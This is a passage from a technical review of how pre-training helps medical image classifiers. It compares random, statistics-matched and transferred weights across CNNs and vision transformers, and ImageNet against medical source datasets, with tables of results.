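When several fine-tuned networks share a basin, with no barrier between them, averaging their weights often produces a single network that is better than the originals and takes no more compute to run than one of them. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) tests this on a text model fine-tuned several times with different random seeds. With one training recipe, averaging pairs of networks raised mean accuracy from 92.6% to 93.7%, while the best single network reached 93.0%. With another recipe, averaging pairs added only 0.4 points, which could be chance, and the averaged networks did no better on average than the best single network.

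Averaging is risky when the networks end up in different basins, which can happen even if they started from the same pre-trained weights. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied copies of the pre-trained language model BERT that others had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training data and the random weights of the output layer. They fell into two groups, with high barriers between the groups but no large ones within them. One group relied on whether the two sentences contained the same words, and the other was more sensitive to grammar. All the copies started with the same features but learned to use them differently.

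## Five medical datasets and four architectures, 2022

The 2019 experiments on medical images used only convolutional networks, and most of their datasets were large. Matsoukas and colleagues again compared random, statistics-matched and transferred weights, this time on five medical datasets, the largest about 90 times the size of the smallest, and added two vision transformers. They concluded that pre-training works mainly through reused features, and that the 2019 result was a special case that arises when a convolutional network learns from a large dataset that looks unlike ImageNet. Their scores support this well for vision transformers, but less well for dataset size and distance from ImageNet, because the two largest datasets were also the two most distant.

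| Dataset | Images | Task | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS 2019 | 3,662 | Grading diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs | Kappa |
| DDSM | 10,239 | Detecting masses in mammograms | AUC |
| ISIC 2019 | 25,331 | Sorting skin lesions into nine diagnoses | Recall |
| CheXpert | 224,316 | Recognising 14 kinds of finding in chest X-rays | AUC |
| PatchCamelyon | 327,680 | Detecting cancer in small pieces of lymph node tissue | AUC |

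Kappa measures agreement with the true grades and is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In the quadratic version used here, an error of two grades counts four times as much as an error of one. Recall is the share of true cases that the network finds.

The convolutional networks were ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, and the transformers were DeiT-S and Swin-T. All four have between 22 and 29 million weights, so size can't explain much of the difference between them. Matsoukas and colleagues trained each network five times from each starting point and used Kaiming initialisation for the random weights.

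### Why a vision transformer has less inductive bias

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so even before training it combines nearby pixels and treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears. This is part of its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to learn some things more readily than others.

The standard vision transformer comes from Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts an image 224 pixels square into 196 patches, each 16 pixels square, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. To this it adds a position embedding, a second list that marks where the patch came from. Each block of the network then has two steps. In the first, called attention, every patch produces a query, a key and a value, and the network computes

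attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per patch, and d is the length of a query. The better a patch's query matches another patch's key, the more of that patch's value it takes in. The softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. In the second step, a small network called an MLP processes each patch separately.

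In a vision transformer, any patch can use information from any other from the first block onwards, and the untrained position embeddings don't indicate which patches are neighbours, so the network has to learn this from data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained transformers on ImageNet alone without strong regularisation, they were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. With 14 to 300 million images, the transformers matched or beat the best convolutional networks. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) reports that even after training, the early and middle layers of a vision transformer respond less consistently to shifted images than those of convolutional networks.

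DeiT-S keeps nearly all of this design. Swin-T limits attention to local windows and works at several scales, which restores much of the inductive bias of a convolutional network. Matsoukas and colleagues rank the four networks, from least to most inductive bias, as DeiT-S, Swin-T, Inception-v3 and ResNet-50.

### Dividing the gain

Each cell below gives the mean score from random weights, matched statistics and transferred weights, in that order.

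| Dataset | DeiT-S | Swin-T | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS | 0.684 / 0.721 / 0.894 | 0.689 / 0.722 / 0.906 | 0.835 / 0.796 / 0.873 | 0.845 / 0.848 / 0.888 |
| DDSM | 0.907 / 0.895 / 0.949 | 0.898 / 0.900 / 0.961 | 0.923 / 0.907 / 0.939 | 0.919 / 0.933 / 0.957 |
| ISIC | 0.576 / 0.607 / 0.824 | 0.597 / 0.654 / 0.833 | 0.668 / 0.629 / 0.758 | 0.664 / 0.635 / 0.795 |
| CheXpert | 0.740 / 0.734 / 0.792 | 0.780 / 0.785 / 0.805 | 0.794 / 0.787 / 0.797 | 0.796 / 0.794 / 0.800 |
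| PatchCamelyon | 0.921 / 0.916 / 0.962 | 0.936 / 0.948 / 0.968 | 0.956 / 0.956 / 0.958 | 0.948 / 0.959 / 0.960 |

For DeiT-S on APTOS, pre-training raised kappa by 0.210, from 0.684 to 0.894. Matching the statistics of the pre-trained weights accounted for 0.037 of this gain, and using the exact weights accounted for the other 0.173, or about four fifths.

ResNet-50 on PatchCamelyon shows the opposite. Pre-training gained 0.012, and matched statistics accounted for 0.011 of it. The remaining 0.001 is smaller than the spread between runs. On CheXpert, the same network scored 0.796 with random initialization, 0.794 with matched statistics and 0.800 with pre-trained weights, so the gain was only 0.004, and matched statistics contributed none of it.

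Convolutional networks gained little on the two largest datasets, as Matsoukas and colleagues write. They attribute most of this small gain to the statistics, which would confirm the finding of Raghu and colleagues, but that is true in only one of the four cases, ResNet-50 on PatchCamelyon. In the other three, matched statistics did no better than random weights.

DeiT-S gained more on the large datasets, by 0.052 on CheXpert and 0.041 on PatchCamelyon, and matched statistics reproduced none of this gain. DeiT-S and ResNet-50 were compared on the same images, so neither the size of the dataset nor its distance from ImageNet can explain the difference in their gains. Much of the gain was DeiT-S catching up, though. With transferred weights, it reached 0.792 on CheXpert, still slightly below ResNet-50 trained from scratch. Ke and colleagues had similarly found that, among 16 convolutional networks,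 pre-training mostly helped those that did badly without it. But Swin-T with transferred weights had the highest score on all five datasets.

### When matched statistics do worse than random weights

In 9 of the 20 combinations, the statistics-matched network scored lower than the randomly initialised one. Some of these differences are within the noise, but the one for Inception-v3 on APTOS is not. That network scored 0.796 with matched statistics, 0.835 with random weights and 0.873 with transferred weights. Pre-training therefore improved on random weights by 0.038. The gap between transferred and matched weights, which is supposed to measure feature reuse, was 0.077, but about half of it arose because the matched control did worse than random weights.

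One possible cause is that learned weights are correlated, so their variance may not suit weights drawn independently.

The learning rate is another possible cause. The matched networks trained at a rate of 0.0001, the same as the transferred ones and a third of the rate for random weights. A low rate helps to preserve learned features, but a statistics-matched network has none to preserve and might have done better with larger steps. Matsoukas and colleagues searched for suitable rates but chose only one per starting point, which they used for all datasets and architectures. If 0.0001 was too low for some of the matched networks, their scores are too low and the estimates of feature reuse are too high.

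A more cautious estimate is the score with transferred weights minus the higher of the random and matched scores. This measures the gain over the better of the two starting points without learned features.

| Dataset | DeiT-S | Swin-T | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS | 0.173 | 0.184 | 0.038 | 0.040 |
| DDSM | 0.042 | 0.061 | 0.016 | 0.024 |
| ISIC | 0.217 | 0.179 | 0.090 | 0.131 |
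| CheXpert | 0.052 | 0.020 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| PatchCamelyon | 0.041 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The main pattern held. On the three smaller datasets, all four networks did better with the exact pre-trained weights than with any weights drawn at random. On the two largest, the transformers still did better with the exact weights, but the convolutional networks gained almost nothing from them.

Matsoukas and colleagues also report a strong correlation between the benefit of pre-training and their index of feature reuse, but this partly follows from how the two are defined. The benefit is the transferred score divided by the random score, and the index is the gap between the transferred and matched scores divided by the transferred score. If matched statistics were worth exactly as much as random weights, a benefit of 1.25 would always go with an index of 1 − 1/1.25, or 0.2, whatever the network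 had reused. The correlation therefore adds little to the observation that matched statistics are usually not much better than random weights.

### Transferring only the first blocks

Matsoukas and colleagues tested which layers matter by copying ImageNet weights into the first blocks of the network and giving the remaining blocks random weights with matching statistics. They then increased the number of copied blocks step by step. The scale of the weights stays the same throughout, so a rise in the score after copying one more block must come from that block's exact weights.

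Copying the first few pre-trained blocks into DeiT-S raised its score sharply on all five datasets, and copying more added little. In the convolutional networks, each copied group of layers added a modest amount on the smaller datasets and almost nothing on the large ones. Swin-T behaved like DeiT-S on small datasets and on those similar to ImageNet, and more like a convolutional network when it had plenty of data.

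The later blocks of DeiT-S gain so little from their pre-trained weights that the network may not need them. Matsoukas and colleagues kept the first 5 of its 12 blocks, removed the rest and fine-tuned the shortened network, which needed half the memory and computation. It scored the same as the full network on APTOS, CheXpert and PatchCamelyon, 0.002 higher on DDSM and 0.012 lower on ISIC. These differences are within the spread between runs. Ke and colleagues had earlier removed the last blocks of convolutional networks, which also kept their accuracy on medical images.

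The number of copied blocks affected convergence speed in much the same way. In convolutional networks, each additional group of copied layers sped up training by roughly the same amount. In transformers, copying blocks in the first half of the network sped up training considerably, and copying later blocks helped only slightly more.

Larger versions of ResNet and DeiT benefited slightly more from pre-training than smaller ones, but the pattern across layers stayed the same. Capacity is therefore less likely to explain the contrast between the two families.

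### Weights that move and layers that can be reset

If a network reuses its features, its weights should stay near their starting values. Matsoukas and colleagues measured how far each layer's weights moved during fine-tuning, using straight-line distance divided by the number of weights in the layer. Transferred weights moved less than matched ones, especially where pre-training helped most. The exceptions were layers that handle the raw image or a change of scale, such as the layer that turns patches into numbers in the transformers and the first block at each scale in ResNet-50.

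The measure is better for comparing starting points than for comparing layers. If each of N weights moves by δ, the distance is δ√N, and dividing by N gives δ/√N. A layer with a hundred times as many weights will then seem to have moved a tenth as far, even though each weight moved by the same amount.

The distance a layer moves during training is also a poor guide to whether the change mattered. To measure that, Matsoukas and colleagues used Zhang and colleagues' resetting test, which returns one layer at a time to its starting values. A layer is critical if performance then drops sharply. Zhang and colleagues found that, in a small network that reads handwritten digits, the distance a layer had moved did not clearly predict whether it was critical. *From Natural Images to Medical Scans* reports the same for networks that generate medical images.

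A fine-tuned network starts from the ImageNet weights, so if it still works after a layer is reset to its starting values, the ImageNet version of that layer is still usable in the finished medical classifier. The networks with transferred weights had few critical layers. In ResNet-50, they were at the end and where the scale changes. When Matsoukas and colleagues copied only the first blocks of a transformer, the critical layers were often just after the last copied block, as if the network had adapted the first redrawn layers to the copied ones below.

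If a network still works after a layer is reset to its initial values, that doesn't prove the layer has useful features. In Zhang and colleagues' digit network, every layer except the first could be reset to its original random values with little loss of accuracy. But when they gave a layer new random values instead, accuracy fell to chance. The rest of the network had evidently learned to work with one particular set of random weights. So the useful comparison is between transferred and statistics-matched networks. Resetting layers did less harm in the transferred networks, and the difference was smallest for ResNet-50 on CheXpert and PatchCamelyon, where pre-training had helped least.

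Pre-training has not necessarily failed if the weights move during fine-tuning. *On dataset transferability in medical image classification* (Juodelyte, Ferrante and colleagues, 2024) argues that a good source network for medical images needs both good features and early layers that adapt easily. Its method for predicting transfer therefore uses the gradients in the first layers.

### How useful the features are at each depth

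A last test measures how well each layer already separates the diagnoses. Matsoukas and colleagues recorded a layer's activations for a test image, found the 200 training images with the most similar activations, and predicted the label from those neighbours. If these predictions are accurate, the layer's features are close to what the final decision requires.

In ResNet-50, accuracy jumped in the early layers and again wherever the scale changes. In DeiT-S, it rose steeply within the early blocks and then stayed level, so the later blocks contributed little to the diagnosis. Copying more pre-trained blocks raised the highest score reached at any layer, until about halfway through the transformer. Copying still more sometimes lowered that score slightly, perhaps because the last blocks are specialized for the ImageNet classes.

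The CKA similarity scores are consistent with this. The early and middle layers of DeiT-S stayed most similar to their pre-trained versions, while ResNet-50 stayed similar in all but its final layers. With more training data, both networks began to differ from their ImageNet features at an earlier layer. *Benchmarking transferability of SSL pretraining to same and different modality segmentation tasks* (2026) found high similarity in the low and middle layers of networks fine-tuned to outline structures in CT scans, and large changes near the top.

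For ResNet-50, high CKA similarity is weak evidence of reuse. Matsoukas and colleagues found that this network ended up with similar features in most layers whether it started from transferred or statistics-matched weights. So a feature that resembles its ImageNet version may have survived fine-tuning, or the network may have learned it again, helped by its inductive bias. *Learning Features, Not Layouts* (2026), a study of transfer to medical images, therefore treats CKA as correlated with the benefit of pre-training, not as direct proof of reuse.

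### What the early blocks of a transformer provide

Transferred weights give a transformer useful local attention. Matsoukas and colleagues computed the average distance between each patch and the patches it drew on. When DeiT-S started from matched statistics, attention stayed global throughout the network even after training. The transferred early blocks had a mixture of local and global attention, which the model evidently could not learn from such small medical datasets.

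Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues had found the same mixture in the lowest layers of transformers trained on 300 million images (*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, 2021). When they trained very large transformers on ImageNet alone, the lower layers did not learn to attend locally, and accuracy suffered. DeiT-S is much smaller, which may be why ImageNet was enough for it.

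A network may not need to learn this property from photographs. Trockman and Kolter (2023) observed in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers* that the product of the query and key weights in pre-trained transformers is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so each patch attends most to patches that resemble it. This also favours neighbouring patches, because their position embeddings are similar. The product of the value and output weights is close to a negative multiple of the identity.

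Trockman and Kolter used a formula to write both patterns into the starting weights, without pre-training, and used fixed wave-shaped position embeddings. A small transformer trained on CIFAR-10 then reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% when it started from the usual random weights. Copying the attention weights and position embeddings from an ImageNet network gave 91.2%. On ImageNet itself, the formula added 2.8 to 4.1 points with a simple training recipe, but only about half a point with a longer and stronger one.

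In the three-way comparison, redrawing the weights independently destroys the relation between query and key weights along with the features. Part of the 0.173 gap for DeiT-S on APTOS may therefore come from losing a general structure that a formula could supply, much as synthetic Gabor filters sped up convolutional networks in 2019. None of these researchers tried the formula on the five medical datasets. The formula also leaves the MLP weights random, so it is unlikely to replace everything that pre-training provides.

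Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) tried to separate attention from features directly. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, they trained a randomly initialised transformer on ImageNet while making it imitate only the attention patterns of a pre-trained one. It reached 85.7% accuracy, the same as full fine-tuning, against 83.0% from scratch. Its features were no more similar to the fine-tuned network's than those of a network trained from scratch. But the pre-training had also used ImageNet images. On iNaturalist 2017, a collection of plant and animal photographs, training from scratch gave 49.7%, attention patterns alone 69.3% and full fine-tuning 75.9%. Attention accounted for about three quarters of the gain there, and medical images differ even more from ImageNet.

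The result also depends on the network that supplies the attention patterns. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 families of pre-trained transformers in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*. In four families, imitating or copying the attention gave worse results than training from scratch, because the new network lacked components that the original had. They also copied different parts of DeiT-S, then trained the whole network on ImageNet for 20 epochs. Copying only the attention weights added 5.7 points, copying only the MLP weights added 11.7, and copying both added 12.2. So in the architecture that Matsoukas and colleagues used, most of the benefit was available without the pre-trained attention weights, at least when source and target were the same.

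### Dataset size and distance from ImageNet

Matsoukas and colleagues measured each dataset's distance from ImageNet with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced for judging artificially generated images. One runs both sets of images through an Inception network trained on ImageNet and records the activations of a late layer. With means m₁ and m₂ and covariance matrices C₁ and C₂, the distance is

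FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If a feature has mean 3 and standard deviation 1 in one set, and mean 5 and standard deviation 2 in the other, the distance is 4 + 1 = 5.

ISIC was closest to ImageNet, at a distance of 141, followed by DDSM at 155, APTOS at 160, CheXpert at 181 and PatchCamelyon at 202. CheXpert and PatchCamelyon are also the two largest datasets. ResNet-50 gains almost nothing from pre-training on either one, which could be because it has enough images to learn its own features, because ImageNet features don't suit these images, or both.

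The three smaller datasets can't settle this either. The largest of them is the closest to ImageNet, and ResNet-50 gained most on it, which suggests that distance matters. But ISIC is scored by recall, APTOS by kappa and DDSM by AUC, so the gains aren't directly comparable. Among the three datasets scored by AUC, the effect of size depends on the network. ResNet-50 gained 0.038 on the 10,239 mammograms and at most 0.012 on the two large datasets. DeiT-S gained about as much on the mammograms (0.042) as on PatchCamelyon (0.041), which has 32 times as many images.

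The distances are rough. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) points out that Inception features are specialised for telling ImageNet classes apart, so many of the activations on very different images are coincidental. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) also found strong bias in FID estimates from up to 10,000 images, enough in some cases to reverse which of two sets was closer. *AdAM* (2023), however, found that about 2,600 images gave nearly the same value as a full set of 70,000. The 5-point difference between DDSM and APTOS should probably be ignored, but the 40-point difference between ISIC and CheXpert is harder to dismiss.

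Even an accurate distance might not predict transfer well. *Cats, not CAT scans* (van den Brandt, Fok and colleagues, 2021) compared nine source datasets on three medical targets using two other measures of similarity, one based on human judgements and one on a network. Both correlated only weakly with the benefit of pre-training.

Training on random subsets of CheXpert or PatchCamelyon could separate the effect of size from that of distance. Earlier experiments had varied each factor alone. Raghu and colleagues found that pre-training helped less as they used more retinal images. Neyshabur and colleagues used the same number of images from every target and found that pre-training helped most on photographs. Both size and distance therefore probably affect how much pre-training helps a convolutional network.

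It is less clear whether they also determine how much of the help comes from scale. In 2019, Raghu and colleagues found that matched statistics gave ResNet-50 about three quarters of its gain on 10,000 retinal images. For the same disease and network, matched statistics gave only 0.003 of the 0.043 gain on the 3,662 images of APTOS. A large dataset cannot explain the 2019 figure, because 10,000 images is about the size of DDSM. The random baseline is a more likely reason. In 2022 it had Kaiming initialisation and its own learning rate, whereas the 2019 networks all trained with the same settings, so better-scaled weights may have improved more on the earlier baseline.

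## Natural or medical images as the source

Changing the source dataset is another way to test the two explanations. If a network reuses the features it learned in pre-training, pre-training on medical images should help more with a medical target than pre-training on photographs, because the features should suit the target better. If pre-training only supplies a good starting point, such as weights of a suitable size, the source should matter little. In most comparisons since 2023, pre-training on photographs has worked about as well as pre-training on medical images, or better.

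### ImageNet and RadImageNet on seven tasks

In 2022, Mei and colleagues released RadImageNet, a set of labelled radiology images about as large as ImageNet, and reported that it was a better source than ImageNet for small radiology tasks. *Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging* (Juodelyte, Jiménez-Sánchez and Cheplygina, 2023) repeated four of the seven experiments from Mei and colleagues and added four datasets.

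On five different splits of each dataset, they fine-tuned published ResNet-50 weights from each source and also trained the network from random weights. The table gives the mean AUC when all layers could change from the start.

| Target | Images | Random | RadImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid ultrasound | 480 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 64.9% |
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | 85.2% | 91.0% | 94.3% |
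| Mammograms | 3,568 | 68.3% | 74.3% | 75.4% |
| Knee MR scans | 5,222 | 93.2% | 97.3% | 96.5% |
| Chest X-rays | 5,856 | 97.9% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Lymph node tissue | 10,000 | 83.2% | 87.5% | 92.9% |
| Skin lesions | 10,015 | 95.8% | 96.2% | 97.4% |

Pre-training on ImageNet improved results by an average of 4.6 points over random initialisation, and pre-training on RadImageNet by 2.8. But on the five radiology targets, the differences between the two sources are hardly larger than the variation between splits. ImageNet is clearly ahead only on lymph node tissue and skin lesions, which are colour images from outside radiology. This is what we would expect if pre-training helps through feature reuse, since features learned from radiology images should be least useful on those two targets.

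The pattern did not hold when Juodelyte and colleagues changed the training procedure. In a second set of runs, they first trained only the output layer and then trained the whole network. ImageNet now led on all seven targets, with its largest lead, 6.9 points, on mammograms.

The gains over random initialisation are probably overstated. Every network was trained at a learning rate of 0.00001, which was not tuned for any of the targets. Matsoukas and colleagues had settled on a rate 30 times higher for networks starting from random weights. Training lasted at most 200 epochs, or about 18,000 steps on the target with the most steps, and stopped early if the validation loss had not fallen for 30 epochs. A network that started from random weights may still have been far from fully trained by then.

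### A ranking that depends on the learning rate

The learning rate also affects the comparison between the two sources. Mei and colleagues used a rate of 0.0001 for 30 epochs, and only 349 of the 480 thyroid images. Juodelyte and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with both sets of settings on both versions of the dataset.

| Thyroid images | Learning rate | Epochs | ImageNet | RadImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
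| 349 | 0.0001 | 30 | 81.7% | 85.4% |
| 349 | 0.00001 | up to 200 | 87.6% | 85.9% |
| 480 | 0.0001 | 30 | 62.8% | 64.3% |
| 480 | 0.00001 | up to 200 | 64.9% | 62.7% |

RadImageNet scored higher with the original settings, as Mei and colleagues had reported, but ImageNet scored higher with slower and longer training. On the 349 images, the new settings raised the ImageNet network's score by 5.9 points and the RadImageNet network's by only 0.5. In all four rows, the difference between the sources is smaller than the standard deviation between splits, so neither ranking is secure. Including the other 131 images lowered every score by about 20 points, far more than changing the source did.

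Juodelyte and colleagues therefore do not claim that ImageNet is the better source in general. They recommend a higher learning rate and more epochs for RadImageNet weights than for ImageNet weights. If they are right, the single low learning rate in their main comparison favoured ImageNet.

### Different features, similar mistakes

After pre-training on ImageNet, the first-layer filters looked like Gabor filters, while those from RadImageNet were blurrier. This agrees with the 2019 finding that networks trained from scratch on retinal photographs or X-rays do not develop Gabor filters. The first layers changed little during fine-tuning, so the two networks often reached similar scores with quite different filters.

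Juodelyte and colleagues used CCA to measure how much the other layers changed during fine-tuning. ImageNet features changed less than RadImageNet features. The two networks became less alike after training on the same target, and their early layers were no more similar than those of two random networks. The comparison with random networks is weaker evidence of a difference than it seems, because Cui and colleagues showed with CKA that random networks can also look alike. The divergence during fine-tuning is stronger evidence. One explanation Juodelyte and colleagues suggest is that at least one of the networks memorised its small target dataset, since networks that memorise tend to end up less similar.

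Their predictions were much closer than their features. To measure this, the researchers counted how often two networks were both right or both wrong about an image. If the networks have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and make mistakes independently, this should happen with probability

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

If two networks are each 90% accurate and make errors independently, they should both be right on 81% of images and both wrong on 1%, for an expected agreement of 82%. The fine-tuned networks agreed more often than expected by this calculation, and more often than they had before fine-tuning. Some images may be hard for any network, or both networks may have picked up the same misleading cues from the target data.

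Finally, Juodelyte and colleagues tested whether networks that kept more of their features also gained more from pre-training. For each layer, they compared the gain in AUC on the seven targets with the CCA similarity between the layer's features before and after fine-tuning. Higher similarity was not associated with larger gains in any layer, for either source. They conclude that the benefit may not come only from reusing early features.

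This is weak evidence against feature reuse, because there are only seven targets and they leave different amounts of room for improvement. On chest X-rays, the random network already reached 97.9%, so pre-training could have added at most 2.1 points, however useful its features were. The pattern across targets also doesn't hold between the two sources, since the ImageNet network changed less and usually scored higher.

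### Retinal images and a specialised network

Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025) asked in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* whether eye clinics need networks pre-trained on eye images. A foundation model is a large network pre-trained once for many later uses. RETFound, a foundation model for the retina, has 303 million weights and was pre-trained on retinal images without labels. Isztl and colleagues compared versions of it with general-purpose networks of 23 to 87 million weights on four tasks. One task used optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows the retina in cross-section, and the other three used photographs of the back of the eye.

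| Task | Images | Mean accuracy from scratch | Mean accuracy pre-trained | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight categories in OCT scans | 24,000 | 91.76% | 96.94% | 5.18 |
| Glaucoma | 114,381 | 81.54% | 90.66% | 9.13 |
| Diabetic macular oedema | 2,264 | 87.43% | 98.13% | 10.70 |
| Grading diabetic retinopathy | 143,669 | 48.72% | 67.13% | 18.41 |

These gains come from comparing different sets of networks, since the pre-trained averages cover eight or nine networks and the others only four. The gains for single architectures vary widely. On macular oedema, pre-training added 20.3 points to the transformer SwinV2-tiny but only 4.2 to the convolutional network ConvNeXtV2-tiny. On glaucoma, it added 19.9 and 7.5 points respectively. Matsoukas and colleagues had also found that transformers depend more on pre-training.

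The largest gain came on the largest dataset, which is surprising because in *Transfusion* pre-training hardly helped ResNet-50 on an even larger set of retinal photographs. The baseline may be part of the reason. Isztl and colleagues trained all networks for 100 epochs in batches of 256 images. For macular oedema, with about 1,600 training images, this amounts to only 600 to 700 steps, far too few to show what a network can learn from scratch. For retinopathy, it amounts to about 45,000 steps, which is more reasonable.

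They also left out the usual random flips, rotations and colour changes during training to isolate the effect of the starting weights. Transformers without pre-training tend to need such changes most. However, the retinopathy set already contained altered copies, which had enlarged it by about 55%, so it has fewer distinct photographs than its size suggests. The 18.41-point benefit of pre-training is therefore specific to this training recipe and probably overstates what a well-tuned network would lose by starting from scratch.

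The best version of RETFound, the specialised network, had the highest accuracy on only one of the four tasks, retinopathy grading, with 71.15% against 69.61% for SwinV2-tiny. SwinV2-tiny has about one-eleventh as many weights and did slightly better on the F1 score, which counts rare and common grades equally. On the other three tasks, the best general-purpose network beat RETFound by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Isztl and colleagues conclude that retinal pre-training is worthwhile only for fine distinctions between classes of very unequal size.

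However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the source images, because RETFound also differs from SwinV2-tiny in size, architecture and training method. A closer match is a general-purpose network with 87 million weights, also pre-trained with DINOv2. The DINOv2 version of RETFound beat it by 2.4 points on retinopathy and 0.2 on macular oedema. Retinal images may have helped a little, but RETFound's greater size could also explain the difference.

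### Chest X-rays as a source for teeth

The cleanest comparison is in *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (Rahman and Bagci, 2026), which used one architecture, DenseNet121, to sort 5,300 X-rays of single teeth into healthy, decayed, crowned and root-filled. Rahman and Bagci trained the network once from ImageNet weights and once from weights learned on chest X-rays. It misclassified 1.5% of the images with ImageNet weights and 4.4% with chest X-ray weights. The corresponding F1 scores, averaged over the four classes, were 0.979 and 0.937.

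Rahman and Bagci trained only the output layer and then the last block, so most of the network kept the features it had learned on the source. Those layers could not have helped merely by being a good starting point for training. For teeth, features from photographs were evidently more useful than features from chest X-rays, even though the dental images were also X-rays. Full fine-tuning might have narrowed the gap. Rahman and Bagci did not train a network from scratch, so the result doesn't show how much either source helped.

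A similar-looking result for brain tumours is much less informative. Abedini, Rahimi and Vaziri (2025), in *General vs Domain-Specific CNNs*, used 10,287 MR images and reached 68% accuracy with a DenseNet121 pre-trained on RadImageNet, against 93% with a ConvNeXt-Tiny pre-trained on ImageNet. But EfficientNetV2S, also pre-trained on ImageNet, reached 85%. Two networks with the same source therefore differed by 8 points, so we cannot attribute the 25-point gap to the source alone. Abedini and colleagues also fine-tuned for at most ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001, although the advice for RadImageNet weights is to use a higher learning rate and train for longer.

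The architecture can also determine how much a network gains from a given source. *Learning Features, Not Layouts* measures this for outlining breast lesions in ultrasound images. The score is Dice, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the sum of their areas. ImageNet pre-training added 4.3 points to a standard vision transformer with 23 million weights. It added 15.1 points to a transformer of the same size whose attention mostly compares feature maps instead of positions in the image. A stricter test changed only the type of attention within the second network, and the gain fell from 15.1 points to 2.2. Without pre-training, the two versions scored about the same. Researchers who change the architecture along with the source could easily mistake an effect of the architecture for a difference between medical images and photographs.

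### From CT scans to MR scans

*Benchmarking transferability of SSL pretraining to same and different modality segmentation tasks* (2026) keeps the source fixed and changes the target. The researchers pre-trained a Swin transformer on 10,412 unlabelled CT scans, using nine methods, and fine-tuned it to outline organs and tumours in CT and MR scans. If pre-training helps because features are reused, CT pre-training should help more on CT scans than on MR scans. The study has no network pre-trained on photographs, so it cannot show whether natural or medical images are the better source.

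The most accurate method, SMIT, hides parts of a scan and trains the network to fill them in. It also trains the network to match the outputs of a slowly changing copy of itself. In the main comparison, SMIT raised the Dice score for abdominal organs on CT from 0.66 to 0.79. For lung tumours, the score rose from 0.61 to 0.725 on CT and from 0.625 to 0.79 on MR. With more labelled CT scans, the gain shrank to 0.05 for organs (100 scans) and 0.07 for tumours (350 scans).

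The comparison was fairer to the baseline than in the retinal study. Networks could train for up to 1,000 epochs on the larger sets and 3,000 on those with 5 to 20 scans, stopping early only to prevent overfitting. The pre-trained networks learned faster, but too little training time is unlikely to explain the whole remaining gap. However, all networks used the same learning rate, which may not have suited the baseline's random weights.

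The researchers also used CKA to compare features before and after fine-tuning on 5 scans, 10 scans and the larger sets. On CT, the features in SMIT's low and middle layers stayed similar in all three cases. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell views of one scan from views of another, kept very little of its original features with 5 or 10 scans. The same was true of DINO, which trains a network only to agree with a slowly changing copy of itself. SMIT was also the most accurate method in these cases, which fits feature reuse.

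The MR results fit less well. Features changed a great deal at every depth with every method, yet SMIT's gain on lung tumours was larger on MR (0.165) than on CT (0.115). The two tumour datasets contain different patients and different numbers of scans, so the gains are not strictly comparable. Still, pre-training clearly helped on MR even though the features changed. In contrast, when contrastive learning was fine-tuned to outline organs on MR, its pattern of similarity was nearly the same with few scans as with many, but it was the least accurate method.

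With more MR scans to learn from, SMIT's low and middle layers stayed closer to their pre-trained state on the organ task, although more data might have been expected to change them more. The network may fit the peculiarities of individual patients when it has only a few scans, and rely more on the general features it already has when it has many.

### Variety and generic patterns

The original prediction is based only on how close a source is to the target, and it leaves out ImageNet's advantages. Juodelyte and colleagues point out that RadImageNet has a similar number of images but comes from a limited number of patients, and also differs in colour and in the number of classes. A network may learn fewer distinct patterns from thousands of scans of similar anatomy than from the same number of photographs of animals, tools and buildings. Closer features from a narrow source could then be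 as useful as more varied features from a distant one, and the scores would be the same even if all the benefit came from features.

The patterns that a medical network reuses may also be so simple that almost any images can supply them. Synthetic Gabor filters sped up training even though they were not learned from photographs. Gavrikov and Keuper, cited by Juodelyte and colleagues, found that medical networks do not learn fundamentally different distributions of filters from other networks. If the features a network carries over are edges and textures, then even feature reuse predicts that the choice of source images will matter little.

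The initialisation account is just as flexible. Pre-training on ImageNet can still give better results than pre-training on medical images if the ImageNet weights happen to have a better scale or to lie in a region where training goes more smoothly. Neither explanation is therefore ruled out if photographs give better results, or if the two sources perform equally well.

Matching the sources, for instance by training on equal numbers of grey images with the same number of classes, would make the experiment more decisive. So would applying Mean Var to the weights from each source. If the ImageNet version still beat the RadImageNet version, the scale of the weights would explain at least part of the difference. If the difference disappeared, it must have depended on how the weights were arranged. None of the studies from 2023 to 2026 described here included this control.

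## Generating medical images, 2026

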